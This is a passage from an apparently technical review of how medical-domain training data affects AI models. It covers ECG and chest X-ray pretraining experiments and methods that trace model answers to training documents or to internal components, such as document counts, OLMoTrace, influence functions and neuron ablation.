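In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned label-pretrained transformers and compared them with randomly initialised copies. On all six tasks, the pretrained networks needed fewer labelled recordings to reach the same error. When the number of labelled recordings doubled, the number saved by pretraining grew about 3.4-fold for the diagnoses in CPSC2018 but only 1.3-fold for structural heart disease.

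None of the three ECG studies pretrained the same network on phase-shifted ECGs or on another kind of signal. We therefore don't know whether the EEG result on waveforms also holds for ECGs, or how much of the gain requires pretraining on ECGs. As with EEGs, though, architecture can matter more than pretraining, and pretraining helps most when its task resembles the final one.

### ECGs paired with written interpretations

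ECG training has its largest effect in models that answer in words. In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed the model that did well on initial diagnosis but poorly on step-by-step reasoning in the KAIST benchmark. They started from Qwen3-VL 8B, added an encoder for the raw signal, and fine-tuned the model on ECGs with written interpretations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct diagnoses and supporting evidence.

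The experiment tested interpretations of 2,381 ECGs. DeepSeek-V3.1 graded each interpretation on several qualities, including the accuracy of its diagnosis and how well it used measurable features of the recording.

| Model | Type | Diagnosis accuracy | Use of ECG features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | general | 13.4 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | general | 20.0 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | general | 31.5 | 47.3 |
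| MedGemma 27B | medical | 25.2 | 42.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | medical | 27.3 | 26.2 |
| PULSE | ECG | 66.1 | 41.6 |
| GEM | ECG | 74.7 | 65.3 |
| ECG-R1 | ECG | 80.3 | 80.6 |

The models wrote free-text interpretations, so there is no simple chance level to compare these scores with. But the 60-point gap between Qwen and ECG-R1 is very large for a model and its base. Fine-tuning accounts for 59 of those points and reinforcement learning for one.

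The extra encoder is not the main reason for the gap. Jin and colleagues report that ECG-R1 beat GEM with only the signal or only the picture, even though GEM had both. ECG-R1 must therefore have scored above GEM's 74.7 from the picture alone, and Qwen had the same kind of picture.

The comparison still doesn't separate learning to read ECGs from learning how the expected answers are worded and which diagnoses are common. A useful control would be to fine-tune Qwen on the same material with each interpretation attached to the wrong patient's ECG, so that it could learn the wording and which diagnoses are common but not how to read the recordings.

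The grading may also favour ECG-R1. The grader, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote 30,000 of the interpretations in ECG-R1's training set, so it may have given higher scores to answers in its own style. Those interpretations were for recordings from MIMIC-IV-ECG, and test recordings from the same hospital would be easier for ECG-R1 than those from a new one. The KAIST results cannot rule out this advantage, because that benchmark uses the same sources as ECG-R1's training data.

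Four cardiologists also rated interpretations of 100 of the test ECGs. For overall satisfaction, they gave ECG-R1 an average of 4.38 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for GEM and 2.66 for GPT-5.1. ECG-R1 therefore leads the general model even when DeepSeek isn't the grader, though DeepSeek's grading might explain the size of the gap in its scores.

The other models, both general and medical, have almost certainly trained on plenty of cardiology text. Jin and colleagues found that their interpretations were often well organised and included the items a report should cover, but with incorrect details. GPT-5.1 made better use of ECG features than PULSE, yet its diagnoses were right less than half as often. It seems that a model can learn how to discuss an ECG from text, but needs training on recordings or pictures of them to recognise an abnormality.

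Medical training in general added little. The six medical models' diagnosis accuracies ranged from 17 to 29, overlapping heavily with the open general models' range of 11 to 25.

Jin and colleagues attribute the general models' errors to a shortage of good ECG interpretations in their training data. Fine-tuning Qwen on such interpretations tests that idea much better than comparing Qwen with Llama does. If Qwen had already learned from many similar interpretations, adding more would probably not have quadrupled its score. Qwen also didn't stand out among the general models here. The ranking of general models seems unstable too, since Gemini 3 Pro had one of the lowest diagnosis scores, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash had the highest completion rate in the KAIST study.

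### A closer control with chest X-rays

Unlike the ECG studies, *From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026) compares image models that differ only in the subject of their pretraining data. Krones pretrained copies of a small vision transformer on 100,000 chest X-rays, 100,000 retinal scans or 100,000 chest CT slices. Each copy learned without labels, by the same method, for 1,000 passes through its images. Krones then fine-tuned every copy five times, with different random seeds, to detect 14 findings in the NIH ChestX-ray collection.

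The general baseline had the same architecture, but its weights came from supervised training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The scores are average AUROCs, which cover five findings for the three outside collections.

| Pretraining | NIH | VinDr (Vietnam) | PadChest (Spain) | CheXpert (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| Photographs | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
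| Retinal scans | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.884 | 0.721 |
| Chest CT | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.868 | 0.718 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.797 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.741 |
| Photographs, then chest CT | 0.761 | 0.770 | 0.872 | 0.719 |
| Photographs, then chest X-rays | 0.804 | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.749 |

On the NIH images, pretraining on chest X-rays raised the score by 0.149 over no pretraining. Pretraining on retinal scans raised it by 0.126, or 85% as much. The remaining 0.023 depended on using X-rays and is the estimate of $E$ with retinal scans as the control. With chest CT as the control, the estimate is 0.041.

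Matching the pretraining data to the benchmark made a larger difference on VinDr, where pretraining on retinal scans gave only 60% of the gain from pretraining on X-rays. A benchmark that uses images from the same hospital as the fine-tuning data can therefore understate the value of domain pretraining.

Krones concludes that specialised pretraining data beats large general datasets only when it is close to the target. The results for this transformer fit that conclusion, but the CT results suggest that closeness is hard to judge by subject. CT scans show the same organs as chest X-rays, yet pretraining on them helped less than pretraining on pictures of the retina. When Krones pretrained the ImageNet model further on CT scans, the model's NIH score fell by 0.018, perhaps because the new training overwrote useful features.

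Architecture also matters. ResNet50, a convolutional network pretrained only on ImageNet, scored 0.803 on the NIH images, almost the same as the transformer pretrained on photographs and then X-rays. On the three outside collections, the transformer scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher than ResNet50.

Krones also pretrained some copies on NIH images, which gave the highest NIH score in the study, 0.811. But only 86,524 NIH images were outside the test set, so at least 13,476 of the 100,000 images used for pretraining must have been test images. This pretraining did not use the labels. Compared with pretraining on X-rays from MIMIC, pretraining on NIH images raised the NIH score by 0.005 to 0.007 and lowered the VinDr score.

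Krones pretrained each copy once, so the five seeds capture only the variation from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lasted only 30 passes through the data, and a network that starts from random weights may need longer, so the study probably overstates the benefit of pretraining as a whole. This affects the comparison between X-rays and retinal scans much less, because both copies had the same amount of pretraining.

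### When domain pretraining makes a difference

Domain-specific pretraining may help less when a model could already have learned much of what the task requires from other data, which would help reconcile these results and those for text and EEG. A general language model has usually trained on billions of tokens of medical text, so more of it often adds only a few points. The same model may have trained on few ECGs with careful interpretations, and adding those can greatly improve its diagnoses. In the X-ray study, the network learned most of what it needed from retinal scans, presumably because edges, textures and shapes are useful in any image.

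The benefit of pretraining also depends on the number of labelled examples. With thousands of labelled ECGs, a well-chosen network can learn most diagnoses without pretraining. The large gain in classifying heartbeats came from a task with only 20 training patients. The network that located heartbeats during exercise trained on only eight patients, yet pretraining hardly helped, probably because a heartbeat is a sharp spike and easy to find. Pretraining still improved S4's prediction of sex by 0.02 on the very large MIMIC collection, where labels were plentiful.

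Even suitable recordings may help little if the model can do the pretraining task without learning what it needs for the final task. EEG models pretrained to reconstruct motor-imagery recordings learned little about the imagined movements. Networks pretrained to predict six heart-rhythm labels transferred well to other diagnoses but poorly to predicting a patient's sex. Krones also found that the pretraining task mattered when the images were identical. Starting from random weights, the transformer scored 0.797 on the NIH test after pretraining on MIMIC X-rays without labels, but 0.723 after pretraining to predict their labels.

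## Linking answers to training documents and to parts of the model

The experiments so far compare average scores, so they can show that domain data helps but not why a model gave a particular answer. Other methods examine individual answers, either by relating them to documents in the training corpus or by searching for the parts of the network that produced them.

### Counting the documents that mention a fact

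A model should recall a fact more reliably if thousands of its training documents contain it than if only one does. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this on trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question about where Dante was born, their program counted a training document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

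The counts are rough. Of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand, 33% contained all the information needed to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

To test whether the relevant documents caused the correct answers, Kandpal and colleagues took sets of 100 questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all of those documents from the corpus, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. The retrained model did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence of causation, but the two models' training was not matched. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the retrained model also had 30% fewer training steps, which Kandpal and colleagues say made it slightly worse overall.

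Two of their other results suggest that document counts explain which questions are hard for a model better than they explain why one general model outscores another. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM was over four times as accurate as the smallest, although both had the same training corpus. The researchers also compared four large, mostly web-based corpora and found that much the same facts were common in each, with rank correlations of at least 0.94.

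A model can also learn a fact that these counts miss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments in which removing mentions of an entity suppressed learning. It also cites a study in which models recalled some facts that had no matching documents, perhaps by guessing a common answer or drawing on related facts.

### Counting medical facts

*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) counts how often three open corpora use doctors' abbreviations in their medical sense. Because "CA" can mean cancer or California, GPT-4o checked samples of the documents. For abbreviations from an existing set of clinical notes, the correlation between the count and a model's accuracy was between 0.56 and 0.72.

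Some abbreviations are common in hospitals but almost absent from the web. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in a collection of discharge notes from one hospital, but in only about 12 documents in Dolma. Every model in the study except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong.

Training on hospital notes can fill this gap. MeLLaMA 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on that hospital's notes, scored 84% on 100 abbreviations from the same hospital's notes, compared with 61% for its base model. Part of the gain may therefore be specific to that source. OpenBioLLM 70B, another medical model, scored 3 points below its Llama 3 base. Size also made a large difference. On the same corpus, the original LLaMA scored 54% with 7 billion parameters and 71% with 65 billion.

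In the most recent medical application, *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, November 2026) compared how often text mentions the conditions a drug treats and its contraindications, the conditions that make the drug dangerous. The comparison was made within each of 574 drugs so that famous drugs would not distort the result. Wikipedia articles and PubMed abstracts together named 29.0% of the uses in the sample and 15.9% of the contraindications.

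The researchers then tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions about such facts. Between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on uses but only 5 on contraindications. No version scored above 27.2% on contraindications, where guessing would give 20%. A further test of three models from different developers, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, showed that contraindications were not difficult in themselves. Adding a passage that named the disease raised accuracy by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on uses.

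Rayeed and colleagues consider training exposure a plausible but unproven explanation, because Qwen's corpus is undisclosed and they counted mentions in other text. One of their results suggests that exposure is not the whole explanation. Among facts that Wikipedia mentions, the largest Qwen got 84.2% of the uses right but only 40.0% of the contraindications. That group included only 40 contraindications, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the gap arises because articles describe a drug's uses at the start and put its warnings in long lists.

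When a model's training corpus is closed, studies often use counts from other text as a substitute. *From memorization to generalization* uses articles in PubMed Central to estimate how often a model saw a biomedical term or its database identifier. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) reports that exposure to identifiers was the strongest predictor of whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B matched terms to their identifiers correctly.

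### How far the counts alone can go

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, used document statistics to answer MedQA questions directly. GPT-4o first listed five findings from each case, such as double vision and a drooping eyelid. A program then scored each possible diagnosis:

$$S_d = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\big(C(d,x_i)+\delta\big) - (k-1)\log\big(C(d)+\delta\big)$$

Here $C(d,x_i)$ is the number of times diagnosis $d$ and finding $x_i$ appear near each other in the corpus, $C(d)$ is the number of times the diagnosis appears, and $k$ is the number of findings present in the patient. The small constant $\delta$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The second term keeps a disease from scoring highest just because people write about it a lot.

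On 719 diagnosis questions with five options, this program scored 46.7% using counts from Dolma. OLMo 7B, a language model pretrained on Dolma, scored 44.1%. Replacing Dolma with RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's corpus, changed the program's score by only 2.2 points. By this crude measure, the two corpora contain similar amounts of useful information about diagnosis.

The program and OLMo were both right on 24.8% of the questions, only slightly more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. Their similar scores therefore do not mean that OLMo answers by counting. OLMo may still use associations between diseases and symptoms, but evidently not in the same way as the program.

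### Searching a corpus for an answer's wording

If the corpus is open, one can also start from an answer and search for matching text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that does this for OLMo models, covering 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining and post-training data. It relies on an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each answer, the system does the following:

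1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the corpus.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which are usually long and contain uncommon words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how much wording they share with the prompt and the answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. In one example, OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and the search found a line of its calculation in the post-training data.

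A match shows that the text was available to the model in training, but not that the model learned the answer from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes. For example, OLMo might write that people with myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, should not take the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and the search might find the same sentence on a web page. Removing that page from the training data might not change the answer if hundreds of others give the same warning.

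Finding no match is also weak evidence that a fact was missing from the corpus, which may express it in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the matching text, and in longer passages the true source no longer ranked first.

A model may fail to use a fact even when it is in the training corpus. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 on questions about entities that appear exactly once in its pretraining data. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 84%, while the model's own answers were right 54% of the time. The two tests may not be equally hard, so the size of the difference means little. But the result suggests that wrong answers can come from a failure to retrieve a fact as well as from a lack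 of exposure to it.

### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions get closer to cause. They estimate how an answer would change if the developer trained the model again without a particular document. Measuring this exactly for every document would take about 3 billion training runs for OLMo 2. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, give the usual approximation, which needs only the finished model:

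$$f(\hat{\theta}_{-i}) - f(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

Here $f$ could be the model's error on a medical question, $\hat{\theta}$ is the finished model's weights, $\hat{\theta}_{-i}$ is the weights it would have had without document $i$, and $N$ is the number of documents. The gradients $g_i$ and $q$ describe how small changes to the weights would affect the model's error on the document and on the question, respectively. The Hessian $H$ describes how the average training error curves around the final weights. If the same changes to the weights would reduce both errors, the result is usually positive, meaning the model would do worse on the question without that document.

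The hardest part to compute is $H$, which has an entry for every pair of weights, or 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a compact approximation of $H$ to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. Computing a gradient for every training document also takes a lot of computation. Sindlinger and colleagues limited their search to samples of about 5 million sentences, even though they used small models.

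The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which neural networks rarely do. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attribute this to approximation errors and to the method's definition of influence, because a change in a model's weights does not necessarily change its behaviour.

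Dai and colleagues checked the estimates by retraining models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They tested 15 points of grammar. For each one, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that were not direct examples of it, about 2.5% of the corpus. In every case, accuracy fell more than it did when they removed a similar set of random sentences, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Influence scores can therefore identify groups of sentences that affect accuracy, at least in very small models.

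Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. After confirming that a model had learned the fact or pattern from those sentences, they checked whether influence scores would identify the sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. The researchers also cite a study of larger models in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases, and another in which keyword search was better at finding such documents.

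These results are compatible with those of Dai and colleagues, because a sentence can help a model learn a fact without stating it. Finding the source of a fact is therefore a different task from finding the text that most affected an answer.

Neither retraining study used medical questions. In principle, adding up the scores of all the medical documents in a corpus could estimate how much a benchmark result depends on them. But the formula works best for very small changes to the training data, and it estimates the effect of removing text, whereas measuring $E$ requires replacing it.

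### What medical tuning changes inside a model

Researchers can also study the network itself, without any training data. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned version. In one test, each model saw a term in a hospital note and chose its definition from five options. In the other, it had to decide whether a term was jargon in its context. UltraMedical did worse on both:

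| Test | Questions | Llama (%) | UltraMedical (%) | UltraMedical, reweighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 1,495 | 76.1 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Identifying jargon | 2,990 | 58.8 | 53.1 | 56.1 |

The difference on definitions could be due to chance. On the other test, UltraMedical got 368 questions wrong that Llama got right, and in 367 of them it classified an ordinary word, such as "tablet", as jargon.

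To see what had changed, Keng and Sun split each model's output into contributions from its attention heads, which move information between words, and its MLP blocks, which process each word separately:

$$\text{scores} = \sum_j w_j\,(U \cdot C_j)$$

$C_j$ is the output of component $j$, $U$ converts it into a score for each answer option, and the multiplier $w_j$ is normally 1. The researchers measured how accurate each component would be by itself. On definitions, the same four components were the most accurate in both models, and the correlation between the two models' rankings of components was 0.72. On identifying jargon, the correlation was 0.59.

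Keng and Sun then adjusted only the multipliers, using a separate set of questions. This recovered about half of UltraMedical's deficit in identifying jargon, mostly by suppressing components that favoured the answer "jargon". They conclude that medical tuning changed the emphasis on existing knowledge without reorganising it. This conclusion covers only the components' direct contributions to the answer, although components also affect it indirectly by changing the input to later ones. Keng and Sun did not control UltraMedical's training, so they cannot identify which data or training method caused the shift.

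### Disabling selected neurons

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, looked at smaller parts of the network. A neuron in an MLP block affects the rest of the network through a column of weights, $w_c$. The researchers flattened one column at a time, keeping the sign of each weight but replacing its size with the column's average:

$$\hat{w}_c = \operatorname{sign}(w_c)\cdot \operatorname{mean}(|w_c|)$$

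They measured how much this reduced the margin, meaning the correct option's score minus that of the strongest wrong option. In each of six medical models, they selected the 38 to 66 neurons whose flattening reduced the margin on MedQA clearly more than flattening random neurons did. They then disabled all the selected neurons together by holding each one's activation at its average value. The table shows the effect on accuracy:

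| Model | MedQA, before → after (%) | Change, MedQA (points) | Change, MedMCQA (points) | Change, PubMedQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMed-8B | 71.3 → 42.9 | −28.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 62.1 → 47.9 | −14.2 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| Meditron3 7B | 60.4 → 47.1 | −13.3 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| BioMed-L3 8B | 73.3 → 60.8 | −12.5 | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 69.6 → 57.5 | −12.1 | −5.0 | −0.4 |
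| AFM-OpenMed 4.5B | 50.8 → 44.6 | −6.2 | +1.6 | −0.4 |

AlphaMed-8B lost 28.4 points on MedQA after the researchers disabled 64 neurons, but lost nothing on MedMCQA. The researchers chose the neurons for their effect on MedQA, so the larger loss there is unsurprising and is not strong evidence that the model had memorised MedQA questions. The neurons might store facts that MedQA tests, help the model follow long patient descriptions, or reflect exposure to similar questions. They also had some effect on MedMCQA, where flattening them one at a time reduced the average margin.

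Shreyas and colleagues did not disable an equal number of random neurons for comparison, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from disrupting the network in general. They also did not run this accuracy test on the general base models, so it is unclear whether medical training created the dependence on these neurons. Running it on a medical model and a matched control, both built from the same base model, would help show whether medical data was the cause.
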